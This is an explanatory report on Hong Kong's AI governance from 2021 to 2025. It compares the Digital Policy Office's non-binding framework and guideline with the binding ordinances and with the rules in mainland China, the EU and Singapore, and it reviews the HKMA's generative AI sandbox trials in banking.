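# Hong Kong government guidance on artificial intelligence, 2021–2025

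## Guidance and binding law in Hong Kong, on the mainland and abroad

Hong Kong is a special administrative region of China with its own legislature and courts and a common law system that dates from British rule. It has no statute devoted to artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2021 and 2025 the government relied instead on published guidance, trials in which firms tested products under a regulator's supervision, and existing statutes, known locally as ordinances. Most of these ordinances predate the widespread use of generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request.

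Hong Kong's main government guidance on AI is in two documents. The Ethical Artificial Intelligence Framework of 2021 ("the 2021 framework") began as a manual for government departments. The Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application Guideline of April 2025 ("the 2025 guideline") is for anyone who builds, supplies or uses generative AI in the city. Officials have since begun to ask whether guidance is enough. In December 2026 the Secretary for Justice, Paul Lam, said that a working group had initially reviewed more than 600 existing laws and that the government was considering new legislation, according to 东方财富网's *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规 已初步检视超600条现行法例* (2026).

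### What makes guidance non-binding

Non-binding guidance, or soft law, consists of official rules of conduct that carry no legal penalty of their own. However, a company that disregards official advice on personal data may by the same act break the data protection statute, which does carry penalties. The Digital Policy Office's *Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application Guideline* (2025) states in its preamble that it is offered "for reference by various sectors", and a developer commits no offence by not reading it.

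Unlike guidance, the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, Cap. 486 ("the Privacy Ordinance"), is legally binding. It applies to every organisation in Hong Kong that controls personal data, whether or not the organisation uses AI. The Privacy Commissioner can order anyone who breaches it to remedy the breach, and disobeying the order is a crime.

The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which licenses securities firms, can attach conditions to a firm's licence that bind only that firm. A common condition forbids the firm to hold client assets. A firm that breaches a condition risks a fine or the loss of its licence.

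A regulator's circular is harder to classify as guidance or binding law. In November 2019 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, sent every bank a letter on AI, *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The HKMA wrote that "Banks are expected to take these principles into account", but let them apply the principles in proportion to risk because it feared that rigid requirements would hold the technology back. The letter is formally guidance, but the HKMA authorises banks, inspects them and can restrict what they do, so a bank has reasons to comply that a software start-up reading the 2025 guideline does not have. In September 2024 the HKMA asked banks with significant local operations to study whether AI could improve their monitoring for money laundering. By November 2025, 48 institutions had done so, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's tracker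 of Hong Kong AI rules.

The Digital Policy Office states on its page for the 2021 *Ethical Artificial Intelligence Framework* that government bureaux and departments should adopt the framework's principles, practices and assessment in their AI projects, while other organisations may use an adapted version for general reference. A department that skips the assessment is accountable to its superiors but not to a court.

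In *Hong Kong's emerging AI governance framework*, the lawyers Wu and Fu suggest that guidance may partly take on the force of law without a vote in the legislature. They expect regulators, business partners and "possibly courts" to treat the government's documents as a measure of reasonable conduct. This is plausible, because a judge in a negligence case has to decide what a careful firm would have done, and an official checklist is convenient evidence. But it is still a forecast, as Wu and Fu cite no judgment in which this has happened.

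### Who issues the guidance, and which ordinances already apply

Responsibility for AI guidance lies with several bodies, whose powers differ a good deal.

The Digital Policy Office (DPO), the government's technology policy office, replaced the Office of the Government Chief Information Officer in July 2024 and is responsible for both the 2021 framework and the 2025 guideline. It advises the whole economy but does not issue licences. For the guideline, it commissioned research and recommendations from the Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center (HKGAI), which operates with government funding. HKGAI launched its own language model in February 2025. *Governing the Future*, a set of DPO slides (Chan, 2025), reported that all government bureaux and departments had joined a pilot of a document assistant that runs on the model. HKGAI therefore proposed rules that apply to it as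 a developer, so it has relevant expertise but also an interest in how demanding they are.

The Privacy Commissioner (PCPD) enforces the Privacy Ordinance and publishes AI guidance. HSF Kramer points out that following the guidance is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the ordinance are mandatory. The HKMA and the SFC issue guidance to the firms they supervise. The Financial Services and the Treasury Bureau (FSTB), the government department for financial policy, sets out the government's stance and leaves supervision to the regulators. The Judiciary has guidelines for its judges and staff, and the Department of Health has a technical reference for AI medical devices.

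Behind the guidance stand ordinances that apply to AI in the same way as to any other tool:

- **Privacy.** The Privacy Ordinance (Cap. 486) covers the personal data that an AI system collects, uses or stores.
- **Copyright.** The Copyright Ordinance (Cap. 528) already protects works generated by AI. In July 2024 the government opened a consultation on an exception that would let developers copy works for text and data mining without a licence. It aimed to introduce a bill in the first half of 2025, but HSF Kramer, whose tracker runs to March 2026, had seen none.
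- **Anti-discrimination.** Four ordinances, on sex, disability, family status and race, reach an employer whose recruitment software rejects people on those grounds just as they reach one who does so by hand.
- **National security.** The national law of 2020 and the local Safeguarding National Security Ordinance of 2024 apply to prohibited acts and publications, whatever software helped to produce them.

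Wu and Fu also cite the licensing and conduct requirements under the Securities and Futures Ordinance, the rules against money laundering, and common law duties such as the duty of care.

The main documents up to the end of 2025 appeared in this order:

- **1 November 2019:** HKMA circular with high-level principles on AI, for banks.
- **5 November 2019:** HKMA (2019) circular on consumer protection where banks use big data analytics and AI.
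- **2021:** the 2021 framework, for government departments.
- **August 2021:** PCPD guidance on the ethical development and use of AI.
- **August 2023:** revision of the 2021 framework to take account of generative AI.
- **September 2023:** PCPD leaflet with ten tips for users of AI chatbots.
- **June 2024:** PCPD model framework for protecting personal data in AI.
- **19 August 2024:** HKMA's *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a circular for banks.
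- **9 September 2024:** HKMA circular on using AI to monitor suspicious activities.
- **October 2024:** FSTB policy statement on responsible AI in the financial market.
- **November 2024:** SFC circular on generative AI language models, for licensed firms.
- **March 2025:** PCPD checklist for employers whose staff use generative AI.
- **April 2025:** the 2025 guideline.
- **December 2025:** version 2.0 of the 2021 framework and version 1.1 of the 2025 guideline.

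Sources give different dates for the first DPO document. HSF Kramer says it was published in June 2023, whereas the Digital Policy Office's *Policies, Laws, Guidelines and Technical Standards* says the government formulated it in 2021 and updated it in August 2023. The government's date is the better one to use.

### Why mainland rules do not apply automatically

The mainland's binding rules on generative AI do not automatically apply in Hong Kong, although the city is part of China, because it has its own legal system under the National People's Congress' *Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region* (1990). The Basic Law preserved the city's common law and existing ordinances (Article 8) and gave it legislative power (Article 17) and courts with the power of final adjudication (Article 19).

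Under Article 18 of the Basic Law, the laws in force in Hong Kong are the Basic Law itself, the laws the city had before 1997, and those its legislature has enacted since. National laws apply only if they are listed in Annex III of the Basic Law and Hong Kong has promulgated them or passed local legislation to apply them. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can add laws to the list after consulting the Hong Kong government and its own Basic Law committee, but only laws on defence, foreign affairs and other matters outside the city's autonomy. The Hong Kong government's trade office in New York, HKETO New York (2023), counted 14 listed laws, on subjects such as the national flag, nationality, the garrison and national security, none of which was an AI law.

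The list of national laws that apply in Hong Kong can change, as it did when the Standing Committee added the national security law in 2020. Article 18 also lets Beijing apply national laws by order in a state of war or emergency. Adding ordinary rules on chatbots and image generators to the list, however, would first require showing that the subject lies outside Hong Kong's autonomy, and the city has issued its own AI guidance since 2019.

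Digital Policy Office officials give the mainland documents a prominent place. The slides for the office's *AI Governance in Immediate Action* (2025) list the mainland's generative AI and labelling measures before Hong Kong's own documents, and Chan put the same measures under the heading "at the Country Level". The slides describe national policy that Hong Kong wants to align with and do not change Article 18, though a business could easily mistake them for a list of its obligations.

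### What the mainland requires, and when it reaches a Hong Kong firm

Seven Chinese central government agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) ("the Interim Measures"), in force since 15 August 2023. The Interim Measures bind providers of generative AI services to the mainland public. A provider must train its models on data from lawful sources, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and take steps against discrimination. It is responsible as the producer of the generated content, which must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not, for example, incite separatism. A provider that finds illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities.

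Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. Penalties come mostly from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those statutes set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025 and set out one of these duties in detail. Providers must add a visible or audible explicit label to specified kinds of content, and an implicit label in the file's metadata that names the provider and gives a reference number. Platforms must then check what users upload. If the metadata confirms that AI made the content, the platform marks it as generated; if only the uploader has declared it, the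 platform marks it as possibly generated; if there is neither but the platform detects traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected of being generated. Users must declare AI content that they post, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A provider may supply a file without an explicit label if the user requests this and accepts the duty to label it, but the provider must then keep the logs for at least six months. In the 2025 guideline, the DPO also wrote of "mandating clear labelling", but the guideline is not legally binding and no Hong Kong ordinance requires such labelling.

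White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China* explains that the Interim Measures apply to companies that serve the public on the mainland, wherever they are incorporated. The law firm interprets "China" as excluding Hong Kong. A Hong Kong company that sells a chatbot to consumers in Shenzhen is therefore a provider under the measures, even if it supplies the service through a programming interface. The same company is not covered if it serves only Hong Kong customers. Article 2 also exempts firms that develop or use generative AI internally and offer nothing to the mainland public.

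It is unclear whether the rules cover a Hong Kong website that mainland residents can reach but whose owner never sought them as customers. Conventus Law warns that accessibility alone may be enough to attract action. Article 2 refers to providing services to the public but does not specify whether being reachable counts. For a provider with no office or staff on the mainland, the practical risk is losing access to users there. Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration call for "technical measures" against non-compliant services from outside the mainland, and Conventus Law considers blocking one of the main options.

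### The European Union and Singapore

The European Union has gone furthest with general AI legislation. Its AI Act, published in July 2024, is a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices at the highest level, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and AI that produces non-consensual sexual images. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, are allowed under strict requirements. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, and systems at the lowest level have none. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT.

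The obligations fall on providers, deployers (those who put a system to use), importers, distributors, authorised representatives and product manufacturers. They also apply to firms outside the EU that serve users inside it, as the DPO warns in the 2025 guideline. The Act therefore covers, for example, a Hong Kong vendor of recruitment software with customers in Germany.

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act's timetable and delayed its heaviest duties. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the first bans applied from February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the remaining provisions followed on 2 August 2026, and the ban on sexual image generators took effect on 2 December 2026. Rules for stand-alone high-risk uses, including recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated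 products on 2 August 2028. The EU delayed these rules partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that firms could use to show compliance. The first of these standards appeared only in October 2026. The German customer's recruitment software therefore already falls in the high-risk category, but its vendor has another year before the rules for that category apply.

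Singapore's approach is the closest to Hong Kong's. It has no AI-specific legislation and relies on existing sector rules and a series of model frameworks (Mayer Brown, 2026). The first framework, published in January 2019 and revised a year later, covers internal governance, risk management and good operating practice. A framework for generative AI followed in May 2024 and also covers incident reporting, testing and the provenance of content. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry (MDDI) announced a third framework, which covers agents, AI systems that plan and take actions for a user with some independence. Because the framework needs no parliamentary vote, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote it, could update it quickly. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*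 (2026) records a new version within four months.

Compliance with Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The DPO cites Singapore and Japan as precedents for its non-binding approach. Its 2025 guideline, though non-binding like Singapore's framework, sorts AI systems into four tiers with the same names the DPO uses for the EU's tiers.

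| | Legal force | Scope | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hong Kong** | Guidance is non-binding; existing ordinances bind | Guidance: government departments, and any organisation or user that chooses to follow it. Ordinances: anyone within their terms, with or without AI | None for the DPO documents; the PCPD for personal data; the HKMA and SFC for the firms they supervise |
| **Mainland China** | Binding rules, with penalties largely under other statutes | Generative AI services to the mainland public, including from abroad; labelling duties also for platforms, app stores and users | Cyberspace Administration of China, with police, telecoms, broadcasting and other authorities |
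| **European Union** | Binding regulation, with the main high-risk rules due in 2027 and 2028 | Providers, deployers and others in the supply chain, including firms outside the EU that serve users inside it | National authorities; the European Commission for general-purpose models |
| **Singapore** | Voluntary frameworks; existing laws bind | Organisations that develop or deploy AI in Singapore | None for the frameworks; sector regulators and the data protection commission for existing laws |

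## How the 2021 framework and the 2025 guideline classify risk

The Digital Policy Office's two documents classify AI systems by risk differently. Under the 2021 framework, an organisation answers yes-or-no questions about a planned system, and the answers determine how senior an official must approve it. The 2025 guideline sets out four risk tiers and attaches measures to each. The same system can therefore be high-risk under one document and limited-risk under the other, as happens with software that screens job applicants.

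### Origins and versions of the 2021 framework

The framework began as an internal manual. The DPO's predecessor later published a version with the government-specific terms removed or adjusted, but sources give different dates for its publication. *U4SSC Case study Hong Kong, China*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), gives September 2022. HSF Kramer gives June 2023, and Bird & Bird's *AI as a digital asset Hong Kong* gives August 2023.

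The Digital Policy Office's amendment table at the front of the framework lists version 1.1 in June 2023 and version 1.3 in August 2023, so both law firms' dates match revisions of a text that already existed. The public release was most likely in September 2022, although the table has no entry for it.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 29 June 2023 | New references to the Privacy Commissioner's 2021 guidance and the mainland's Personal Information Protection Law; updated list of industry standards; additions to an appendix on generative AI |
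| 1.2 and 1.3 | 13 July and 7 August 2023 | Updated references in the generative AI appendix |
| 1.4 | 25 July 2024 | The DPO's name in place of its predecessor's |
| 2.0 | December 2025 | Updates to all five main sections and four appendices; removal of the generative AI appendix |

Without that appendix, the framework mainly covers predictive AI. It defines AI as analytics and machine learning that find correlations in massive data sets and make predictions from them, a definition set by the Digital Policy Office. A department now has to consult the 2025 guideline for chatbots and image generators.

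### How a project passes through the framework

The framework has twelve ethical principles. The DPO puts two of them first and calls them "performance principles". One is transparency and explainability, and the other is reliability, robustness and security. The DPO reasons that nobody can verify whether a system is fair or safe if it does not work reliably. The other ten are fairness; diversity and inclusion; human oversight; lawfulness; data privacy; safety; accountability; beneficial AI; cooperation and openness; and "sustainability and just transition".

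The principles vary in how much they demand. Data privacy restates five principles from the Privacy Ordinance, whereas "beneficial AI" is a single sentence stating that AI should promote the common good. Until December 2025, the definition of fairness also included a warning against datasets that contain discriminatory biases. The DPO dropped that warning in version 2.0 but kept several questions about bias in the impact assessment, so the change probably has little practical effect.

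Responsibility follows the three lines of defence, a model from corporate risk management. The project team builds the system and assesses its risks. A steering committee and an assurance team review the work and approve it. The IT board, or the chief information officer where there is no board, reviews and monitors high-risk systems. An ethics committee with outside advisers is optional, so an organisation can complete the process without external review.

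The team begins with the risk gating questions. A project is high-risk if the answer to any one of these is yes:

- **(a)** Is the system in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation?
- **(b)** Does it bring AI into a social domain where Hong Kong has not used it before?
- **(c)** Does it have a high degree of autonomy, work in a complex environment or critical information infrastructure, and make automated decisions with significant or legal effects? All three conditions must hold.
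- **(d)** Does it use sensitive personal data, for example on health, ethnic origin or political opinions?
- **(e)** Does it make complex decisions?
- **(f)** Does it systematically observe or monitor people?
- **(g)** Does it evaluate or score individuals?
- **(h)** Does it process personal data on a large scale, or combine data sets?

Gate (a) covers a very wide range of projects. The DPO's first example is street lighting that adapts to the weather, which it concludes needs senior review. Such lighting need not collect any personal data, but even a harmless project can attract intense scrutiny. In August 2019, protesters in Kowloon cut down a smart lamppost that they suspected of spying on them. The DPO does not define "intense", so two departments could reach different conclusions about the same project.

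Gate (e) may be even wider. In its notes on that question, the DPO associates higher risk with systems whose decisions people can no longer fully understand or trace. This describes most decisions made with a large neural network. A false alarm does little harm in itself, since a "yes" leads to a senior review, not a ban. But if almost every project goes to the IT board, the board will have less time for the dangerous ones.

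Whatever the answers, the team must also complete the impact assessment, which has 58 questions. Reviewers judge these answers qualitatively. If the steering committee agrees, a team that has not followed a recommended practice can still go ahead by offering a plan to reduce the harm or recording why the project remains appropriate.

The organisation reviews the assessment at four stages:

1. **Project request.** The team answers the gating questions and about 20 others, including who benefits, who is at risk and who has the final say. The IT board or chief information officer endorses high-risk projects, and the steering committee or assurance team endorses the rest.
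2. **Design.** The team adds answers on data, bias and explainability. It answers the questions about outside suppliers before it buys anything from them.
3. **Before rollout.** The team adds the results of performance tests and confirms that the system meets its security requirements.
4. **Operation.** A maintenance team updates the assessment every year, or after a major change, and escalates serious problems.

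The order of these reviews weakens senior oversight. The IT board has to endorse a high-risk project at the first stage, when the team has only described what it means by fairness. Evidence on whether the training data represent different social groups comes at the second stage and test results at the third, but only the steering committee or assurance team has to endorse those stages. The DPO wants the board to challenge high-risk systems on fairness once they are running, and to endorse the final decision "as appropriate". A department could still put a system into service before its board had seen any tests for bias.

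### Roles and tiers in the 2025 guideline

The guideline came from outside the civil service. Its lead authors, Sirui Han, Yike Guo and Hongying Huang, all hold posts at both HKGAI, a government-funded centre, and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Guo directs the centre and is the university's provost. The centre's own tool runs on a model from the mainland company DeepSeek (Liu, *Hong Kong government to use local ChatGPT-style AI tool powered by DeepSeek*). The guideline describes open-source models as typically more transparent than proprietary ones. This view is defensible, since outsiders can examine an open model, but it also favours the centre's own product because DeepSeek releases its models openly.

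The Digital Policy Office divides the guideline's readers into three roles. Technology developers build or train models, or commission others to do so. Service providers turn the models into products. Service users use those products or spread the products' output.

The guideline recommends that developers set up separate teams for data, algorithms, quality control and compliance, although a small start-up could not follow this literally. It also calls for high-risk content, such as deepfakes and images of identity documents, to carry watermarks that cannot be removed. Under the guideline, providers should label generated images and videos, let users keep their data out of future training, and hire independent auditors. Users should check what a system produces and disclose that they used AI.

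The 2025 guideline does not always divide responsibility clearly. Its advice for developers says that responsibility for accuracy must rest with developers and providers, "not users", but its advice for users holds whoever disseminates generated content ultimately responsible for it. If a newspaper publishes a chatbot's false claim, the guideline could be read as holding either the vendor or the newspaper responsible.

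The guideline also lists five dimensions of governance: personal data privacy, intellectual property, crime prevention, reliability and trustworthiness, and system security. These are areas of concern and do not affect a system's risk tier. Fairness appears instead in a separate list of principles.

The guideline describes the tiers in one paragraph and one table. The last column of the table below adds what could make each measure enforceable under current law.

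| Risk tier | The DPO's examples | Measures in the guideline | What could enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unacceptable** | Uses that cause harm or affect human safety; subliminal manipulation | Full prohibition; legal liability for development and deployment | Existing criminal and civil law, if the conduct breaches it |
| **High** | Healthcare diagnostics; autonomous vehicles | Conformity assessments; human involvement; real-time monitoring | Sector rules, where they exist |
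| **Limited** | Recruitment tools; educational AI | Transparency; a way for users to opt out; annual compliance audits | Contracts; privacy and anti-discrimination law for some failures |
| **Low** | Spam filters; creative tools | Self-certification | Contracts |

The DPO defines the tiers briefly and relies on examples, so the boundaries are uncertain. Autonomous vehicles are in the high tier, but they plainly "affect human safety", which is part of the description of the tier above. Read literally, the guideline would both permit driverless cars under supervision and prohibit them. The DPO presumably meant to prohibit systems whose purpose or likely effect is serious harm, but it does not state this. The examples also fit generative AI loosely. A spam filter, for instance, sorts messages and need not generate anything.

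### How a non-binding text can "prohibit"

Hauzen's *Navigating Hong Kong's new generative AI guidelines* notes that the guideline "does not have the force of law". The guideline introduces the tiers as part of a "proposed" governance framework and says that systems in the top tier "should be prohibited". Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *HK releases guideline concerning generative AI* (2025) treats the prohibition and the liability as suggestions. Marketing-Interactive's *Policy office* reported instead that the office had urged the government to ban such systems. The word "proposed" somewhat supports that reading, but the guideline contains no draft law and no timetable for one.

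"Full prohibition" is therefore best understood as strong advice against building or using a system. Legal liability arises only under other laws. A person who uses a chatbot to trick people out of money commits fraud, and a company whose careless design injures someone may have to pay damages. A court would apply the law of fraud or negligence in these cases and would not need to decide the system's tier.

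The assessments and audits have a similar gap. A conformity assessment checks that a product meets set requirements, so it needs both requirements and an assessor. The guideline specifies neither for its high-risk tier. It recommends that providers hire independent auditors, but it names no authority to receive the results and sets no penalty for skipping the audits. The guideline seems to acknowledge the problem, since it says that a clear statement of which authorities have jurisdiction over AI matters would strengthen governance, but it does not provide one.

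A private company decides for itself whether to comply with the measures unless a contract or a regulator requires it to. A hospital, for example, could make an annual audit a condition of its contract with a software vendor, and could then sue if the vendor did not carry it out. A regulator could add a similar condition to the rules for the firms it supervises.

### A tool that screens job applicants

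Suppose a Hong Kong retailer wants software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. Under the 2021 framework, gate (g) includes profiling and predicting a person's performance at work. A "yes" at any one gate makes a project high-risk, so this one needs endorsement from the IT board or chief information officer. Gate (h) may also apply if thousands of people send in applications, and gate (d) if their CVs reveal health conditions or ethnic origin.

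In the impact assessment, the retailer must then consider whether the training samples represented people of different races, genders and ages, and whether the software replaces human judgement. It must also consider what recourse rejected applicants have and how a manual process would compare.

The 2025 guideline gives recruitment tools as an example of limited risk, for which it recommends transparency, an opt-out and an annual audit. The EU AI Act, by contrast, classes software that sorts job applications as high-risk, with binding duties from December 2027.

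The two Hong Kong classifications do not strictly contradict each other, because "high-risk" in the framework determines who approves a project, while a tier in the guideline determines which safeguards the DPO recommends. But an employer who reads only the guideline could easily take "limited" to mean that software that helps decide who gets a job needs little scrutiny. The DPO does not explain why it placed recruitment lower than the EU did. It revised both documents in December 2025 but did not match the framework's gates to the guideline's tiers.

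Another problem with the opt-out is that the guideline grants it to "users", and the user of recruitment software is the employer. The applicant is not a developer, provider or user, and so has no role under the guideline. The framework is better here, because the project team must list everyone the system affects, including members of the public who never use it.

The retailer should treat the tool as high-risk and follow both documents. It should get senior approval and complete an impact assessment before the purchase, then notify job applicants, offer them the option of human review and have the tool audited every year. If the retailer buys a finished product, the vendor is the service provider and should arrange the audit. If the retailer commissions its own software, it counts as a technology developer and takes on that role's duties.

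The Privacy Ordinance and the four anti-discrimination ordinances still apply, whatever the risk tier. HRD's *Employment law risks from using AI* warns in particular about using data from recruitment or performance reviews to train software for later selection exercises. If that purpose is not directly related to the original one, the Privacy Ordinance requires each person's express and voluntary consent. An employer that also recruits in the EU should prepare for the stricter duties there, which Hong Kong's limited-risk measures would not satisfy.

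### What the two documents borrow

The tiers follow the European model closely, and even share the European Commission's example of a spam filter for the lowest risk level. They were already in the first edition of the guideline, since Technology's Legal Edge's *Hong Kong released GenAI technical and application guideline* (2025), written a month after publication, notes the resemblance to the EU's approach. The DPO added annual audits for limited-risk systems, where the EU requires transparency, and self-certification for low-risk ones, where the EU requires nothing. It left out the regulators and penalties used to enforce the European tiers.

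The DPO derives the framework's ten general principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Hong Kong ordinances. It credits the consulting firm PwC for a scheme that sorts AI by how far it acts without human involvement. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Hong Kong*, the guideline's principles align with some of the main topics in the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

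Technical standards make up the longest list of references in the December 2025 framework, with 27 from the International Organisation for Standardisation (ISO), 15 from the engineers' association IEEE and 26 mainland national (GB) standards. They include ISO/IEC 42001, on systems for managing AI, and GB 45438, on how to label AI-generated content. The DPO presents them as examples and does not require certification under any of them.

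Eighteen of the 26 mainland standards in the framework date from 2024 or 2025. The DPO changed only its own name in the July 2024 edition, so it must have added these in December 2025. The other eight are old enough to have been added earlier. The framework had included the mainland's privacy law as an example since June 2023. The guideline also lists three GB standards, on training data, data annotation and the security of generative AI services. It is harder to tell when these were added because version 1.1 of the guideline has no amendment table.

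The December 2025 framework adds a list of laws with which AI projects "must also comply". It includes the Basic Law, the 2020 national security law and the 2024 Safeguarding National Security Ordinance. All three already applied in Hong Kong, so listing them creates no new duty, but a project team checking its legal obligations now finds national security alongside privacy, copyright and discrimination. The DPO puts the mainland's Interim Measures and labelling rules under a separate heading for mainland practices, which is consistent with their not applying automatically in Hong Kong.

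### Evidence that anyone uses them

In November 2025 the Hong Kong Government named the 2021 framework and the 2025 guideline among the DPO's publications for departments, along with the *AI Adoption Guide for Government Bureaux and Departments*. The Social Welfare Department lists all three on its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page and says the adoption guide contains a checklist of best practices and tips on writing prompts.

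The circulation of the two documents is weak evidence that departments use them. In slides from May 2026, the Digital Policy Office (2026) promoted both documents and listed several AI systems in departments, including systems for traffic management, landslide risk assessment and matching job seekers with employers. Traffic management is one of the DPO's own examples under gate (a), and job matching probably falls under gate (g) if the software profiles job seekers. Both should therefore have gone to an IT board or chief information officer. There appears to be no public record of whether they did, or of any completed impact assessment. The government also has not published how many projects were high-risk or how many were stopped after a review.

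There is just as little evidence from private firms. The HKMA could report how many institutions had completed the money laundering study it had requested, but the DPO has no comparable figure for companies that follow its guideline. A trial scheme run by the DPO and the PCPD may provide some of the first documented cases. It offers 15 applicants advice on applying the guideline, and applications close on 30 October 2026.

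## Sandboxes and guidance from financial and privacy regulators

The financial regulators can inspect the firms they license, and the Privacy Commissioner can investigate any organisation that controls personal data. These regulators have run supervised trials of AI and written guidance for organisations they may later examine, whereas the Digital Policy Office cannot inspect the companies that read its guidance.

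### What a regulatory sandbox is

In a regulatory sandbox, firms test a product under a regulator's supervision before general release. A bank in a sandbox reports to the regulator and gets comments while it can still change the design, whereas in ordinary product testing it decides what to test and need not tell anyone the result.

An exemption frees a firm from a rule that would otherwise apply to it, and some sandboxes include limited exemptions. The HKMA's Fintech Supervisory Sandbox, which opened in 2016, lets banks try products on a small number of customers before meeting all the usual supervisory requirements. A pilot licence permits something that would otherwise be unlawful, such as running a driverless car on a public road.

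The HKMA (2024) launched the Generative AI (GenA.I.) Sandbox in August 2024 with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park. The sandbox is mainly a technical trial with supervisory advice. The Privacy Ordinance still applies during a trial because the HKMA has no power to waive it. A bank that completes a trial does not receive a special licence for banking AI, since Hong Kong has no such licence.

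### How a trial runs

Only institutions that the HKMA supervises could apply to the original scheme, with technology companies joining as their partners. Before the second round, the HKMA (2025) added workshops in which banks and fintech firms developed ideas together. A committee of academics and HKMA specialists then chose among the proposals.

The committee considered how innovative and complex each proposal was, what it could contribute to the industry, and whether it would use the shared computers fairly. The HKMA did not list potential harm to customers among these criteria. The trials therefore do not necessarily cover the riskiest uses of AI in banking, and an ordinary but widespread use could easily be passed over for a more novel one.

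Banks run their trials on Cyberport's supercomputer and receive "targeted supervisory feedback" from the HKMA, according to Mayer Brown's *Hong Kong* (2024). The computing is free, according to the HKMA's chief executive in *Transformation of Hong Kong’s Banking Sector under “Fintech 2025”* (2025). In a circular on the first round, the HKMA (2024) invited banks to train new models, fine-tune existing ones (train them further on specialised examples), or try retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The first trials were expected to last six months, with regular reports to the HKMA, according to Timothy Loh LLP's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2024).

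Afterwards the bank decides whether to put the system into service, under ordinary supervision. The HKMA publishes technical lessons for other banks and considers whether to issue more guidance.

Demand for the sandbox has grown with each round. The HKMA received over 40 proposals for the first cohort and over 60 for the second (HKMA, 2025). In March 2026, four regulators opened the scheme to securities firms, asset managers, insurers, pension providers and operators of stored value facilities such as electronic wallets (Timothy Loh LLP, *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox*, 2026). This wider version, Sandbox++, drew nearly 100 proposals (HKMA, *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*).

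| Cohort | Announced | Use cases | Financial institutions | Technology partners | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | December 2024 | 15 | 10 banks | 4 | HKMA report published in October 2025 |
| **Second** | October 2025 | 27 | 20 banks | 14 | Technical tests complete by October 2026 |
| **Sandbox++, first** | August 2026 | 36 | 30 institutions | 27 | Trials due to start later in 2026 |

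### What the first cohort found

The fullest account of the trials is the HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025). Its main figures, which come from the participating banks, are about speed and user opinion:

- Banks cut the time needed to prepare suspicious transaction reports and case narratives by 30–80%. Banks file these reports when they suspect money laundering or other crime.
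- Processing a memo document took about five minutes instead of a day.
- Users rated 86% of outputs favourably.
- Users rated over 70% of AI-generated credit assessments as valuable references.

The HKMA calls these figures "some highlights" and does not name the bank behind each one. They are good evidence that generative AI can save time on paperwork, but weaker evidence of quality, since a user can like a fluent report that contains a mistake. The credit figure also means that users did not find up to 30% of the assessments valuable, which matters a good deal if a loan officer relies on them.

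One bank tested Qwen3-32B, an open model from the mainland company Alibaba, on drafting suspicious transaction reports. It compared the model's drafts with reports by human experts using BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely the wording of one text matches another on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with better instructions and a few examples, the model scored below 0.02. After the bank fine-tuned it on 1,000 annotated samples, it scored above 0.86.

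The HKMA concludes that the tuned model is a "viable tool" for investigators. The scores show that the model learned to write in the expected form, but neither measure would heavily penalise a draft that matched an expert's wording almost exactly and named the wrong account. A better test would count wrong facts and missed grounds for suspicion.

Another bank fine-tuned a small, 7-billion-parameter model to write investment analysis from news. The HKMA reports that it performed comparably to models with more than 70 billion parameters. However, the bank calculated the "hit rates" by comparing the model's output with a larger model's analysis in 500 test cases. The result therefore shows that a small model can imitate a larger one, but not that either model's investment analysis was sound.

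The banks also tested for bias. One asked its chatbot pairs of questions that were identical except for a single attribute, such as the customer's gender or age. It masked those attributes in the answers, then compared more than 500 results for wording, meaning, clarity and tone. This is a sensible design that other companies could copy. The HKMA describes the method and two remedies but does not report how biased the chatbot was.

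The banks found that careful instructions helped reduce hallucination, where a model states false information as fact, but were not enough. They combined these instructions with retrieval, fine-tuning and settings that made the output less random. Some chatbots cited the paragraph behind each answer so that staff and customers could check it. For small business loans, one bank had its model write out its reasoning step by step for the loan officer. This helps the officer spot a wrong revenue figure, but the written steps may not show how the model actually reached its answer.

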